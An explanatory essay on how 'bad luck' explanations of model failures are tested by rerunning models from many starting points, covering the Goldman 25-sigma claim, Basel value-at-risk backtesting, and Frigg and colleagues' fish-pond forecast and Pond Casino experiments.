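# Bad-luck explanations for model failures and how repeated runs from different starting points test them

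## What it means to blame bad luck, and how reruns test the claim

A bad-luck explanation attributes a model's failure to an unrepresentative starting point or an unlucky draw. The model may be a set of weather equations, a bank's estimate of its trading risk or a trained neural network. Its defender maintains that the same model would have done well on most other occasions, which is sometimes true. The usual test is to repeat the exercise from many other starting points and count how often the model fails.

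In a well-known case from the early weeks of the credit crisis, Goldman Sachs disclosed in August 2007 that GEO, its flagship hedge fund, was down 27% for the year so far. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, blamed "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation, or sigma, measures the typical size of a day's fluctuation, so a 25-sigma loss is about 25 times the usual swing. Commentators took this to mean an event that comes once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that if losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a 2-sigma loss occurs about one trading day in 44, a 5-sigma loss about once in 14,000 years, and a 25-sigma loss once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. The paper allows that Goldman may have been unlucky, "albeit to an extent that strains credibility".

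That enormous number comes almost entirely from assuming a bell curve, and that assumption is doubtful. Real market losses have fatter tails, so extreme days are more common than the bell curve implies. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the point in a footnote, arguing that a probability a hundred decimal places larger would still be negligible. This seems too quick. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives a 25-sigma daily loss a probability of about 1 in 74,000, or roughly once in 300 years of trading. That is rare for one fund but not for an industry with hundreds of them. Several such days in a row would still need explaining.

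### Initial conditions and model error

A player at a fair drops a ball into the top of a peg board. The ball bounces down through rows of pegs and lands in one of the slots at the bottom. Someone writes a computer program to predict which slot.

The initial condition is the exact state from which a system, or a run of a model, starts. Here it is the ball's exact position and speed at release. Nobody can measure that perfectly, so the programmer writes down an initial distribution, which is a probability distribution over the initial conditions the ball may have had. She then draws, say, a thousand of them and runs the program once from each. The thousand runs form an ensemble, and the share that ends in each slot serves as a probability forecast. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, describes the same procedure for weather, climate and financial models.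 Forecasters centre a spread of possible errors on their best guess of the present state, sample from the spread and run the model forward from each sampled state.

Repeated runs are needed because of sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the property that nearly identical starts lead to very different later states. Two balls dropped from almost the same point above a pegboard can hit the first peg on opposite sides and finish at opposite ends of the board. A single run is therefore a poor prediction, but if the program is correct, the spread of results across the ensemble still gives reliable odds.

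Structural model error is a different fault. Suppose that real balls spin but the program leaves spin out. Changing the bounciness of the pegs, or any other number in the program, won't make the equations match the board. A larger ensemble doesn't help either, since every run in it lacks spin. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes structural error from parameter uncertainty, where the model has the right mathematical form and only some of its numbers are in doubt.

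Now the program gives the left half of the board a 95% chance, and the ball lands on the far right. The programmer blames bad luck. She says the player released the ball from an awkward spot, and the forecast would have been fine from most others. She can admit that the program leaves out spin and still say that the omission matters only from a few starts. So finding a structural error doesn't refute a bad-luck explanation, but we would still need to know how often the error spoils the forecast.

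To blame bad luck is to claim a low failure rate, meaning that only a small share of the starts in some population lead this model to fail by some criterion. Each part of that claim has to be specified. The population matters as much as the rate, because the program might fail from 1% of the release points spread evenly along the top of the board and from 40% of those directly above a peg. The 1% figure doesn't apply to a player who always starts above a peg. The claim that most other starts would have gone well is neither true nor false until someone specifies which other starts are meant and how often each comes up.

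### Why one failure settles little

Suppose the defender claims a failure rate of 1% and a critic claims 50%. One run takes place and fails. That outcome had a probability of 0.01 on the defender's account and 0.50 on the critic's, so it favours the critic by 50 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the weight this should carry:

odds after the failure = odds before it × ratio of the two probabilities

After the failure, someone with no prior view moves from even odds to 50 to 1 for the critic. Someone who has watched the model perform well for years, and began at 1,000 to 1 for the defender, still ends at 20 to 1 for the defender. Arguments over a single disaster rarely end because both people have reasoned correctly from the same failure.

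Even the factor of 50 assumes that somebody picked the run in advance, but people usually discuss a run because it failed. Suppose a model has made 100 forecasts and a critic brings up the one that went wrong. The relevant chance is now that of at least one failure in 100 tries. That chance is 63% on the defender's account, which assumes a 1% failure rate, and nearly 100% on the critic's. The ratio drops from 50 to about 1.6, so the failure provides almost no evidence for the critic's account.

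In the other direction, a single failure can count against a claimed rate of *p* by a factor of at most 1/*p*. That factor is at most 100 for a claimed rate of 1%, but it can reach 10²³ if the defender calls the failure a one in 10²³ accident. Partners of Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, made the mistake of claiming such a tiny probability. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes at least two of them calling the loss a "10 sigma" event to acquit themselves of incompetence. The book applies Bayes' rule to this excuse, comparing a bell curve with a power law (a distribution whose tails thin out far more slowly). A 10-sigma day has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ on the bell curve and about 2 in 10,000 on the Student t curve used above, whose tails follow a power law. Somebody who started out a million to one in favour of the bell curve would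 end up more than 20 trillion to one against it.

Most bad-luck explanations claim only that a failure is rare, for example that it happens one time in a hundred. That is a reasonable claim about a decent model, but examining a single failure cannot show whether it is true.

### The test, step by step

To check the claim, an investigator needs new runs and some discipline about how to collect them.

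1. Fix the failure criterion before making any new run. For the peg board it might be that the program gave less than 5% to the slot where the ball landed.
2. Fix the population of starts and the rule for drawing from it.
3. Hold the model constant. If the programmer repairs it halfway through, the count describes no particular model.
4. Draw new starts by the rule and keep all of them, the awkward ones included.
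5. Leave out the run that prompted the question. It got there by failing, and in a test of ten runs it would put the rate at 10% or more whatever the truth.
6. Count the failures and give the number of runs beside them.
7. Repeat the exercise from the same starts with a control, meaning a correct model or, where nobody has one, a different model.

The last step, the control, is the easiest to skip. Even a correct model will sometimes give less than 5% probability to the slot where the ball lands, because the true release was in an unlikely part of the initial distribution. The control measures how often this happens. Suppose the model being tested fails from 50% of the starts. If the correct model also fails from half of them, the task is hard or the criterion is too strict, and the failure count isn't evidence against the tested model. If the correct model fails from only 1%, the difference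 is due to a fault in the tested model.

If each run has a 1% chance of failing, 2,048 runs should produce about 20 failures. The count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so anything from 12 to 29 would be unremarkable. Sixty failures would be almost nine standard deviations above the expected count. Unlike in Viniar's case, that figure can be taken literally, because the investigator drew the starts independently and therefore knows the distribution of the count.

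Very few runs can be enough to refute a bad-luck explanation. Five failures in ten new runs favour a 50% failure rate over a 1% rate by about ten million to one, which far outweighs the thousand-to-one prior in the earlier example. Ten runs without a failure favour the 1% rate by about 900 to 1.

Showing that failure is rare takes more runs than showing that it happens less than half the time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 clean reruns, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of clean runs gives this upper bound, so 30 clean runs only show that the rate is below about 10%, and a claim of one in a thousand needs some 3,000. For many models the budget doesn't cover enough runs, which leaves the bad-luck claim unrefuted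 but with little evidence for it.

### Errors in both directions: the bank rules

Nobody can rerun August 2007, but a bank can treat each trading day as a fresh trial of the same risk model. Bank supervisors have a rule based on this idea. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, introduced it in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank's model produces a value-at-risk figure, a loss that the next day's trading should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. The supervisor counts the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and an accurate model will average 2.5 of them.

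It is difficult to decide where to set the cutoff. The percentages below come from the Basel Committee's tables, except the 0.03%, which is 100% minus the tables' 99.97% chance of nine exceptions or fewer.

| Reject the model at | Accurate model (1% exceptions) wrongly rejected | Model with 2% exceptions wrongly accepted | Model with 3% exceptions wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
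| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A supervisor who rejects models at five exceptions will reject about one accurate model in nine and still pass almost half of those that fail twice as often as promised. If she waits for ten exceptions, she will hardly ever reject an accurate model, but she will pass more than three-quarters of those that fail three times as often as promised. With 250 trials and failure rates this close together, no cut-off makes both kinds of error rare.

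The Committee therefore set up three zones. Up to four exceptions fall in the green zone and have no consequence. Five to nine fall in the yellow zone, where the bank's capital requirement normally goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more fall in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The Committee added that it had no interest in penalising banks "solely for bad luck". It has since replaced the 1996 document, but its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the current rulebook, keeps the same probabilities and boundaries, with the middle zone now called amber.

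Bad luck also appears in the Committee's 1996 list of explanations for an exception, next to reporting errors, imprecise models and losses from trading during the day. But the heading, "Bad luck or markets moved in fashion unanticipated by the model", covers two different things. One is random chance, which accounts for the 1% of days that an accurate model leaves uncovered. The other is markets that swung more widely than the model predicted, or moved together in ways it did not predict, and a model with the wrong volatility would produce the same mismatch. The Committee is lenient because nearly all models may miss a sudden bout of volatility, which can be checked by comparing the model with others.

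The percentages in the table are also valid only if each day's result is independent of the others. But turbulent days cluster, and a model that adjusts too slowly for Monday's market is probably too slow for Tuesday's. The Committee noted that a major shift in market conditions could cause a series of exceptions for the same reason, though it wanted supervisors to accept that argument only in extraordinary circumstances.

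The trade publication Risk.net reported in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* that UBS had announced 16 exceptions at the 99% level in 2007, its first since 1998, and that some banks blamed unusually high volatility. An accurate model has less than one chance in 100 million of producing 16 exceptions in 250 independent days. The lack of exceptions in the preceding years is just as hard to reconcile with an accurate model. Over the roughly 2,000 trading days from 1999 to 2006, a 99% measure should have produced about 20 exceptions, and the chance of none is about two in a billion.

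In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, a Federal Reserve study, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) found the same pattern in the records of five large American banks. From the early 2000s through the financial crisis as a whole, the exception rate did not differ significantly from 1% at four of the five, so counting exceptions alone would have cleared those four. Yet almost all the exceptions fell in the crisis, and the data strongly rejected independence at every bank. The risk figures had been far too cautious before June 2007 and far too low afterwards, and the two errors happened to average out. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the record past the crisis and found the figures too cautious again.

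As a control, they also used each bank's own profits and losses to estimate a GARCH model, a standard statistical method that raises its volatility forecast soon after large moves. During the crisis, the GARCH model also had more exceptions than the promised 1%, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. The banks had relied on one to five years of market history, and their figures adjusted slowly. Volatility therefore explains some of the banks' exceptions, but some of the rest came from a correctable weakness in their models.

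### Many points, one forecast

Three of those five banks calculated the day's value-at-risk by revaluing their current positions under the market movements of each past day in their historical window. A window of about three years gives several hundred hypothetical outcomes. Together they produce one figure, which the next day's trading tests once, so they count as one trial rather than several hundred.

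Ensembles make the same confusion easier. A thousand simulated balls released from around one point give one probability forecast for that point. Another thousand would smooth the forecast but could not show whether the program does better elsewhere on the board. To learn that, the programmer has to run a new ensemble from a new initial distribution around a different release point. The points in one distribution represent the forecaster's uncertainty about a single occasion. A bad-luck explanation is a claim about occasions, so testing it takes many initial distributions, one for each occasion. Frigg and colleagues used 1,024 points for each forecast of a fish population, and to answer the objection that they had picked an unlucky distribution, they repeated the forecast from 2,048 others. The relevant sample size for that objection is 2,048, regardless of how many points each distribution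 contained.

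## A fish-pond forecast repeated from 2,048 starting distributions

The fish pond is imaginary. Frigg and colleagues wrote one equation for the true fish population and a slightly different one for the forecaster's model. They ran both equations from the same starting points and measured how far apart the two forecasts ended up, a comparison no real forecaster can make.

### The Demon and his apprentices

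In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence for which nothing would be uncertain, which later writers named Laplace's Demon. Frigg and colleagues describe the Demon as having unlimited computing power and knowing both the true equations and the exact initial condition. They then give it two students, who also have unlimited computing power but lack some of the Demon's knowledge.

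The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations, but her measurements of the starting state are noisy, so she runs the equations forward from a distribution of possible starting states. She can't predict exactly how many fish there will be in eight weeks, but her probabilities are correct given her measurements.

The Freshman Apprentice has the same noisy measurements, and his equations are slightly wrong as well. He knows this and thinks it doesn't matter much. He relies on what Frigg and colleagues call the closeness-to-goodness link, the assumption that a model close to the truth gives forecasts close to the right ones. More precisely, the assumption is that if the true and approximate equations differ only slightly over a single time step, their probability forecasts will differ only slightly at all later times.

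Scientists once made a similar assumption about starting points, according to Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013) in *Laplace's Demon and Climate Change*. They took it for granted that nearly identical starts lead to nearly identical futures, so better measurement would always be enough. Henri Poincaré showed around 1900 that this fails for many nonlinear systems, in which effects aren't proportional to causes. The Freshman uses a distribution of starting points because he has absorbed Poincaré's lesson, but he hasn't applied that lesson to his equations.

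### Two almost identical equations

The pond has a single variable, *x*, the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond could hold. It runs from 0 for an empty pond to 1 for a full one. A map is a rule that turns this week's *x* into next week's, and the Freshman uses the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as a very simple population model:

next *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

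In this toy model, the factor *x* makes the population grow when there are few fish, and the factor 1 − *x* reduces it when they are crowded. A half-full pond is full after one week and empty after two.

The fish actually follow a different map, which mixes the logistic map with a second curve:

next *x* = (1 − ε) · 4*x*(1 − *x*) + ε · (16/5)(*x* − 2*x*³ + *x*⁴)

The number ε sets how much of the second curve goes in, and Frigg and colleagues chose 0.1. The formula looks worse than it is. Write *y* for *x*(1 − *x*). The last bracket is then *y* + *y*², and with ε at 0.1 the true map becomes

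next *x* = 3.92*y* + 0.32*y*²

while the Freshman's is simply 4*y*. Subtracting one from the other gives his error over a single week:

error = 0.08*y*(1 − 4*y*)

This is zero for an empty, half-full or full pond. It reaches its maximum of 0.005 when *y* is 1/8, at densities of about 0.146 and 0.854. So the Freshman's one-week forecast from an exact count is never wrong by more than half a percent of the pond's capacity. The error is structural, because the true map has a *y*² term that he can't reproduce by changing his 4 to another number.

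Checking this requires the 2014 version of the equation, because the one Bradley and colleagues print has a sign reversed. Their version gives 3.92*y* − 0.32*y*², which makes the largest one-week error 0.04, eight times the 0.005 they state.

Here is what the two maps do from an exact start of 0.3, with no measurement error at all.

| Week | Freshman's map | True map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
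| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.025 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 0.304 |

The Freshman's forecasts look excellent for the first four weeks. By week ten he predicts a nearly empty pond, but it is about a third full.

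Each week the missing term adds a new error of at most 0.005, and the logistic map stretches or shrinks the existing gap. The map multiplies a small gap by about 4(1 − 2*x*), ignoring the sign. This factor is almost four when the pond is nearly full or nearly empty and close to zero when it is half full. Over a long run the typical factor is two, so an error of 0.0025, about the average for one week, grows to roughly 0.3 after seven doublings.

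The table also rules out better measurement as a remedy for the Freshman's forecast. In the story, he eventually peeps over the Demon's shoulder to get the exact initial condition, but his forecast still goes wrong.

### The first forecast

Frigg and colleagues first drew one true initial condition at random. According to the working-paper version, they then scattered another 1,023 points around it following a bell curve, which made 1,024 in all. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins, ran every point forward under both maps, and took the share of points that landed in each bin as that bin's forecast probability.

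The Freshman's and the Senior's distributions overlapped well after two weeks and after four, but hardly at all after eight. By then the Freshman gave high probability to densities that were almost impossible under the true equation, and almost none to the densities that would actually occur. The Senior's distribution covered the true outcome at every stage, although she had started from the same 1,024 points.

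The Senior is the control. Her forecast remained sound, so the fault must come from the only thing the Freshman did differently, using the wrong map.

Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect. A small error in a model's structure can ruin a forecast even when the forecaster has allowed properly for uncertainty about the starting conditions. Erica Thompson introduced the name in 2013 as a play on the butterfly effect, the popular term for sensitive dependence on initial conditions. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) questions how common such cases are, and Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that the criticisms fail.

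### The objection, and where the new starts came from

Frigg and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own example, that they picked the starting distribution to make their point. The objector says that most other distributions would not have misled the Freshman like this, and that one bad case shows only that surprises happen now and then.

One bad case is enough to refute the closeness-to-goodness link, because the link is supposed to hold always. But most people who use models believe only that a good model usually works, and a single counterexample doesn't refute that. They can explain the failure as bad luck, and testing that explanation requires counting how often the model fails when it is run from many different starting distributions.

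So they repeated the calculation from 2,048 initial distributions, or about two million simulated ponds under each map. The original case may be among them, since they later refer to "the other 2,047 runs", but one case can change the result by at most a twentieth of a percentage point.

They chose the starting points at random by the natural measure of the logistic map. To see what this is, imagine following the map for a very long time and recording the share of weeks that *x* spends in each part of its range. From almost any start, those shares settle down to the same values. The natural measure is the resulting distribution, and for this map its density has an exact formula:

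density at *x* = 1 / (π√(*x*(1 − *x*)))

The curve is U-shaped. About 20% of weeks fall in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth, but only 13% fall in the middle fifth, between 0.4 and 0.6. Drawing starts by this rule is like visiting the pond in a randomly chosen week, which is sensible for measuring how often forecasts of this pond go wrong. Spreading the starts evenly from 0 to 1 would give too little weight to the nearly empty and nearly full ponds that the forecaster would see most often.

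Frigg and colleagues used the natural measure of the Freshman's map, which is slightly odd because the fish obey the true map, so a random week at the real pond would follow the true map's natural measure. The choice probably makes little difference here, because when they ran both maps for much longer, both distributions came to look like the natural measure of the logistic map.

### A score for disagreement

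With one pair of forecasts, a glance at the graph is enough. With 2,048 pairs, the comparison needs a number, and Frigg and colleagues chose relative entropy. For each bin, take the Freshman's probability and divide it by the Senior's. Take the natural logarithm of that ratio, multiply by the Freshman's probability, and add up the results over all bins:

relative entropy = sum over bins of *p*(Freshman) × ln[*p*(Freshman) / *p*(Senior)]

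Suppose there are only two bins, one low-density and one high-density. The Freshman gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the Senior gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the Senior had given them 0.8 and 0.2, the score would have been 0.04, and if the two had given identical probabilities, it would have been zero.

*Probabilistic Forecasting* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) gives a less tidy example in an earlier version of the story. The pond belongs to a man called McMath, whose model makes him practically certain that it will be less than half full in eight weeks. The true probability is 0.1, so the score for his two-bin forecast is ln 10, or about 2.3.

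The scores are natural logarithms, so a score of 2.3 corresponds to a factor of ten, which means McMath gives the outcome he expects ten times the probability it should have. With many bins, the factor is a kind of average (a geometric mean) of how much the Freshman overrates the outcomes he considers likely.

The formula divides by zero if the Senior has no points in a bin where the Freshman has some, so Frigg and colleagues gave every empty bin a probability of 1/(1,024 × 32), or 1 in 32,768. The maximum score is therefore ln 32,768, or about 10.4, which occurs when all the Freshman's points are in one bin that the Senior leaves empty.

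The first forecast scored 8.23 at week eight, a factor of about 3,750. The score was below the ceiling because the Freshman spread his probability over several bins. If the two distributions share no bins, a score of 8.23 corresponds to an even spread over about nine of the 32 bins.

### What the repeats showed

At week eight, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of the 2,048 cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, and Frigg and colleagues describe these cases as being as disconnected as the first one. The remaining cases, about a quarter, fell in between.

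The cutoff of 7 is lower than 8.23, which makes the comparison with the first case a little generous, but it is still reasonable. A Freshman whose distribution doesn't overlap the Senior's can spread it over at most 31 bins, and even then he scores 6.96. All completely separate pairs therefore score about 7 or more, though some that overlap slightly may too. At a score of 7, the Freshman overrates his favoured outcomes by a factor of about 1,100 on average.

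The figure of 7 depends on the small probability assigned to empty bins. If Frigg and colleagues had used 1 in 1,024, the maximum would have been 6.93 and no pair could have reached 7, though the separated pairs would still have been at the top of the scale. The figure of a quarter is less certain, because they don't say what score they counted as in line, and they seem to have read it off a histogram.

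Bad luck still doesn't explain the failures. Even a 5% failure rate would have produced only about 102 seriously misleading forecasts of the 2,048, and Frigg and colleagues found close to a thousand. They probably didn't have to search for their opening example either, because a random starting distribution had almost an even chance of giving a forecast as bad.

The forecaster was badly misled by almost half of the starting distributions and did well with only one in four, which is too poor a record to blame on bad luck. The objector was literally right that most other distributions would not mislead in such a way, but his explanation required the failures to be occasional.

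Bradley and colleagues break down the repeat differently. They report that of 2,047 further distributions, about a third behaved like the first case, another third diverged less dramatically, and the last third remained relatively close. Chance can't account for the gap between a third and almost half, because the typical sampling error for a share of this size is around one percentage point with about 2,000 independent draws.

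The most likely reason is that the thirds come from an older experiment. Bradley and colleagues took their graphs from the McMath chapter, where Frigg and colleagues had used 49 bins and a different way of scattering the points around the true start. That chapter reports the same thirds from "a large number" of repeats, with the two forecasts overlapping by about 50% in the middle group. The later account seems to pair the older proportions with the newer number of runs.

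The exact failure rate is uncertain because it depends on the set-up and on where one draws the line, so "almost half" is not a fixed property of the pond. But in every version, at least about a third of the forecasts went badly wrong and no more than about a third went well. Neither set of figures supports the belief that failures are rare, though both support the weaker claim that the Freshman avoids disaster more often than not, if a half-overlapping forecast counts as a success.

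### Using the forecast only when it is right

Frigg and colleagues also consider a more cautious defence, which drops the claim that failures are rare and says we should use the model when it is good and ignore it when it is bad. They answer that outside the thought experiment, nobody can tell which occasion is which. We know that the Freshman went wrong at week eight only because we can compare his forecast with the Senior's. A real forecaster who had the Senior's equations would use them instead of the Freshman's.

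The Freshman could not have detected the term he left out from the spread of his ensemble, because the spread reflects only how his own map scatters nearby starting points. A wide spread is usually a reason for a forecaster not to be too confident, but in the first case his distribution was concentrated enough to look informative, even though it was in the wrong place.

He could also keep records. After a few hundred forecasts, he would know that a large share of them go wrong, but to judge whether to trust the next one, he would have to find out which starting densities lead to bad forecasts.

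Frigg and colleagues' answer is weaker for their own example than for the systems they care about. They concede in a footnote that a forecaster may be able to separate good cases from bad when the dynamics are recurrent, meaning that the system keeps returning close to earlier states. The pond is recurrent and has only one variable, so a Freshman with good records could look up what happened the last few times the density was near today's value. Better still, he could plot each week's count against the previous week's. If his counts were accurate enough to start a useful eight-week forecast, a few years of them should show that the points lie below his curve by up to 0.005. He would then correct the curve and no longer need to know when to distrust it.

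The reply is stronger for the climate, which Frigg and colleagues have in mind throughout. A warming climate doesn't keep returning to its old states, so the record of past forecasts is a poor guide to which future ones will fail. Whether the fallback works therefore depends on how often the system returns to the same state.

Another response is to limit forecasts to two or four weeks ahead, where the first pair of distributions agreed. In the McMath chapter, the authors reply that we can't know four weeks is safe unless we already know the true equation. By 2014 they had a stronger reply, the example of a casino that loses heavily on four-week forecasts.

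### Why the two forecasts agree again later

The disagreement fades if the simulation continues past week eight. In the first case, the Freshman's and Senior's distributions had begun to look similar again by week 16, and at week 32 both resembled the U-shaped natural measure.

The map stretches the cluster of starting points every week until it covers the entire range. After that, the forecast gives only the long-run odds of finding the pond at each density, which both apprentices could have given without counting any fish, so the Freshman has not recovered any skill. Frigg and colleagues point out that a forecast that becomes uninformative has a different fault from one that misleads. At week 32 the Freshman can predict very little, but he is no longer overconfident.

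Under the logistic map, any small interval of densities doubles its share of the natural measure each week, until it covers everything or folds back on itself. Eight weeks of doubling multiply the share by 256, so a cluster that starts with more than about 0.4% of the natural measure will have spread over practically the whole range by week eight. In the middle of the range, 0.4% of the measure corresponds to an interval only about 0.006 wide. The two forecasts can be narrow and far apart at week eight only if the apprentices measured the fish density to within about 0.003 either way.

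That exposes a problem in the older chapter, which says its points lay within 0.007 of the true start. A cluster that wide would have spread across the range within about seven weeks, so it could not have produced the concentrated, almost separate distributions that the chapter reports for week eight. The printed radius is probably a mistake. The 2014 paper describes its 1,024 points only as consistent with the true start.

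The failure rate thus depends on how precisely the fish are counted and on the lead time, as well as on the rule for drawing starts. With a rougher count, the Freshman and the Senior would have agreed by week eight on an almost uninformative forecast, and many of the failures would have disappeared. With a more precise count, the two distributions would have stayed compact for longer, and the Freshman would have been misled for longer than in the first case. Lead time matters in the same way. Frigg and colleagues also ran the 2,048 pairs at weeks two and four, but the shares they report are for week eight.

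For this pond, someone interested only in the distant future could ignore the middle period and get tolerably good forecasts from the long-run odds, because the two maps have similar natural measures. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar equations need not have similar natural measures, and that a system whose conditions keep changing, such as the climate, has no fixed long-run distribution to rely on.

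## A casino that sets its odds by the faulty forecast

The Freshman could still rely on his four-week forecasts, which looked almost the same as the Senior's. In the McMath chapter, Frigg and colleagues asked whether a one-month forecast would have been good enough to bet on and answered "Perhaps, perhaps not". In 2014 they returned to the question by having the Freshman accept bets on his four-week forecasts in repeated rounds.

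Betting is a stricter test than looking at a graph, because a bet's value depends on the ratio of the true probability to the one used to set the odds. Suppose the Freshman gives some outcome a 1% chance and the true chance is 3%. On a graph the two curves differ by two percentage points, which is easy to miss, but a gambler who backs that outcome at the Freshman's odds gets a bet worth three times what he pays. Frigg and colleagues claim that regularly getting the distribution slightly wrong is enough for a catastrophe. They have in mind insurers who set premiums and policy makers who make plans using probabilities from imperfect models.

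### The rules of the Pond Casino

The Pond Casino works like a roulette table whose slots are the 32 bins of fish density from the earlier forecasts. A bet placed this week wins if the density four weeks later falls in the chosen bin. The Freshman sets the odds, meaning the total payout per pound staked, including the stake, at one divided by his forecast probability for that bin. If he gives a bin a 10% probability, a winning £1 bet on it pays £10.

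Nine punters start with £1,000 each. In every round, each stakes 10% of his current wealth on bins whose forecast probability falls in his band. The first bets on bins with a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and the bands keep halving until the ninth punter, who bets on everything at 1/256 or below. A punter whose wealth drops under £1 has to leave.

The nine punters look only at the odds on offer and know nothing that the Freshman doesn't. They don't use better probabilities than the house, which is how a card counter beats a casino and how anyone with the Senior's equations could beat the Freshman.

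Suppose the fourth punter, whose band runs from 1/16 to 1/8, bets £100 of his £1,000 on a single bin with a forecast probability of 10%. If he wins, he collects £1,000 and has £1,900. If he loses, he has £900. When the true chance is also 10%, his average wealth after the bet is 0.1 × £1,900 + 0.9 × £900 = £1,000, so the bet is fair. When the true chance is 12%, the average is £1,020.

That small advantage usually won't make him rich, because each win multiplies his wealth by 1.9 and each loss by 0.9. This is what happens over 100 rounds if he wins exactly as often as the true chance implies.

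| True chance of the bin | Wins in 100 rounds | £1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (forecast correct) | 10 | £47 |
| 12% | 12 | £208 |
| 15% | 15 | £1,958 |
| 20% | 20 | about £82,000 |

Even in a fair game, this punter usually ends up nearly broke, and the average stays at £1,000 only because a few lucky punters win enormous sums. For his wealth to grow in a typical run, the true chance must exceed 14%, or 1.4 times the forecast. A punter who spreads his stake over several bins has steadier results, so his wealth can grow with a smaller advantage. Frigg and colleagues don't explain how a punter divides his stake when several bins fall in his band, but they say their conclusions also hold for other betting strategies.

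### The first run and the repeat

In the first run, the casino used the starting distribution from the original forecast. Three of the nine punters soon made huge gains, and another four did so later. After 2,500 rounds, seven had increased their wealth at least tenfold and the other two had gone broke.

The limit on each punter's losses helps to explain this. If the Freshman gives some bins too little probability, he must give others too much, so some bets favour the house. But a punter who makes those bets can lose only his £1,000, while one who bets on the underestimated bins can keep reinvesting his winnings, which have no upper limit.

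Frigg and colleagues again expected the objection that the first run was a "bad luck event" caused by the starting distribution. In the working paper, they described a different kind of bad luck. They had drawn the winning bins at random from the true distribution, so an improbable series of draws might have ruined the casino. A run therefore seems to replay one four-week forecast many times, with a new draw in each round. If so, its 2,500 rounds show how the casino fares from only one start.

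To answer the objection, they reran the casino from 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. This time each casino had £1,000,000, and they recorded its time to bust, the number of rounds until the money was gone. Most casinos lasted only a few rounds, and the last went bust after 40.

So every casino failed. The new runs had new draws as well as new starts, so they tested both kinds of bad luck together. The number of runs is unclear, because the working paper's text gives 2,048 but its graph caption gives 64. The 2014 caption gives 2,048. The conclusion would hold even with 64 runs. By the rule of three, 64 failures out of 64 put the share of surviving casinos below about 5%, and 2,048 out of 2,048 put it below about 0.15%.

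### How often a casino with correct odds would fail

Casinos can go broke by chance even when their odds are right, and Frigg and colleagues don't say how many would have done so here. The simple calculation that follows is not theirs.

The nine punters start with £9,000 between them. To break the casino, they have to win its £1,000,000, so their joint wealth must reach £1,009,000. If the odds match the true chances exactly, every bet is fair, and the punters' average joint wealth stays at £9,000 however long they play.

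Let the punters agree to stop as soon as they reach £1,009,000. Choosing when to stop can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average over many casinos is still no more than £9,000. Punters can't have negative wealth, so the casinos that lose cannot contribute more to this average than the total allows:

share of broken casinos × £1,009,000 ≤ £9,000

The share is therefore at most 0.9%, or about 18 casinos in 2,048, and the real number would probably be lower. Mathematicians call this limit on fair games Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville. It holds for any number of rounds and any way of dividing the stakes, so it applies here even though little is known about how the stakes are divided.

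Against a ceiling of 18, the Freshman lost all 2,048 casinos, most of them almost immediately. Bad luck can't explain that.

By the same reasoning, the first run is much weaker evidence against luck. Seven punters with at least £10,000 each have at least £70,000 between them, and the chance that a fair game turns £9,000 into that much is at most 9/70, or about 13%. Their actual winnings may have been far larger, which would lower the figure. But someone who heard only that seven of nine punters were up tenfold could still reasonably have suspected luck until the repeat ruled it out.

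Bradley and colleagues did run a kind of control. Before introducing any model error, they let punters bet against a house whose model of the pond was correct. They report that these punters "don't make consistently huge gains", and they concluded that the house had passed the test. When they changed the true equation but not the model, most punters quickly grew richer. This is the right comparison, but they give no figures for it. They don't say how many houses they tested, how long the punters played or how many houses failed even with a correct model.

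### Bins with no points in them

The ceiling of 0.9% assumes exact odds, which no casino in these simulations could be sure of having. At four weeks, most of the Freshman's 1,024 simulated ponds may still be close together, leaving many bins empty. The casino calculates its odds as one divided by the estimated probability, so it can't set odds for an empty bin, whose estimated probability is zero.

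The casino must have had some rule for empty bins, because the ninth punter's band starts at zero. For the relative-entropy score, Frigg and colleagues gave empty bins a probability of 1 in 32,768. The working paper says this was the lowest probability "in our calculations", which could include the casino's. But neither version gives a separate rule for the odds or says whether bets on empty bins caused the ruin.

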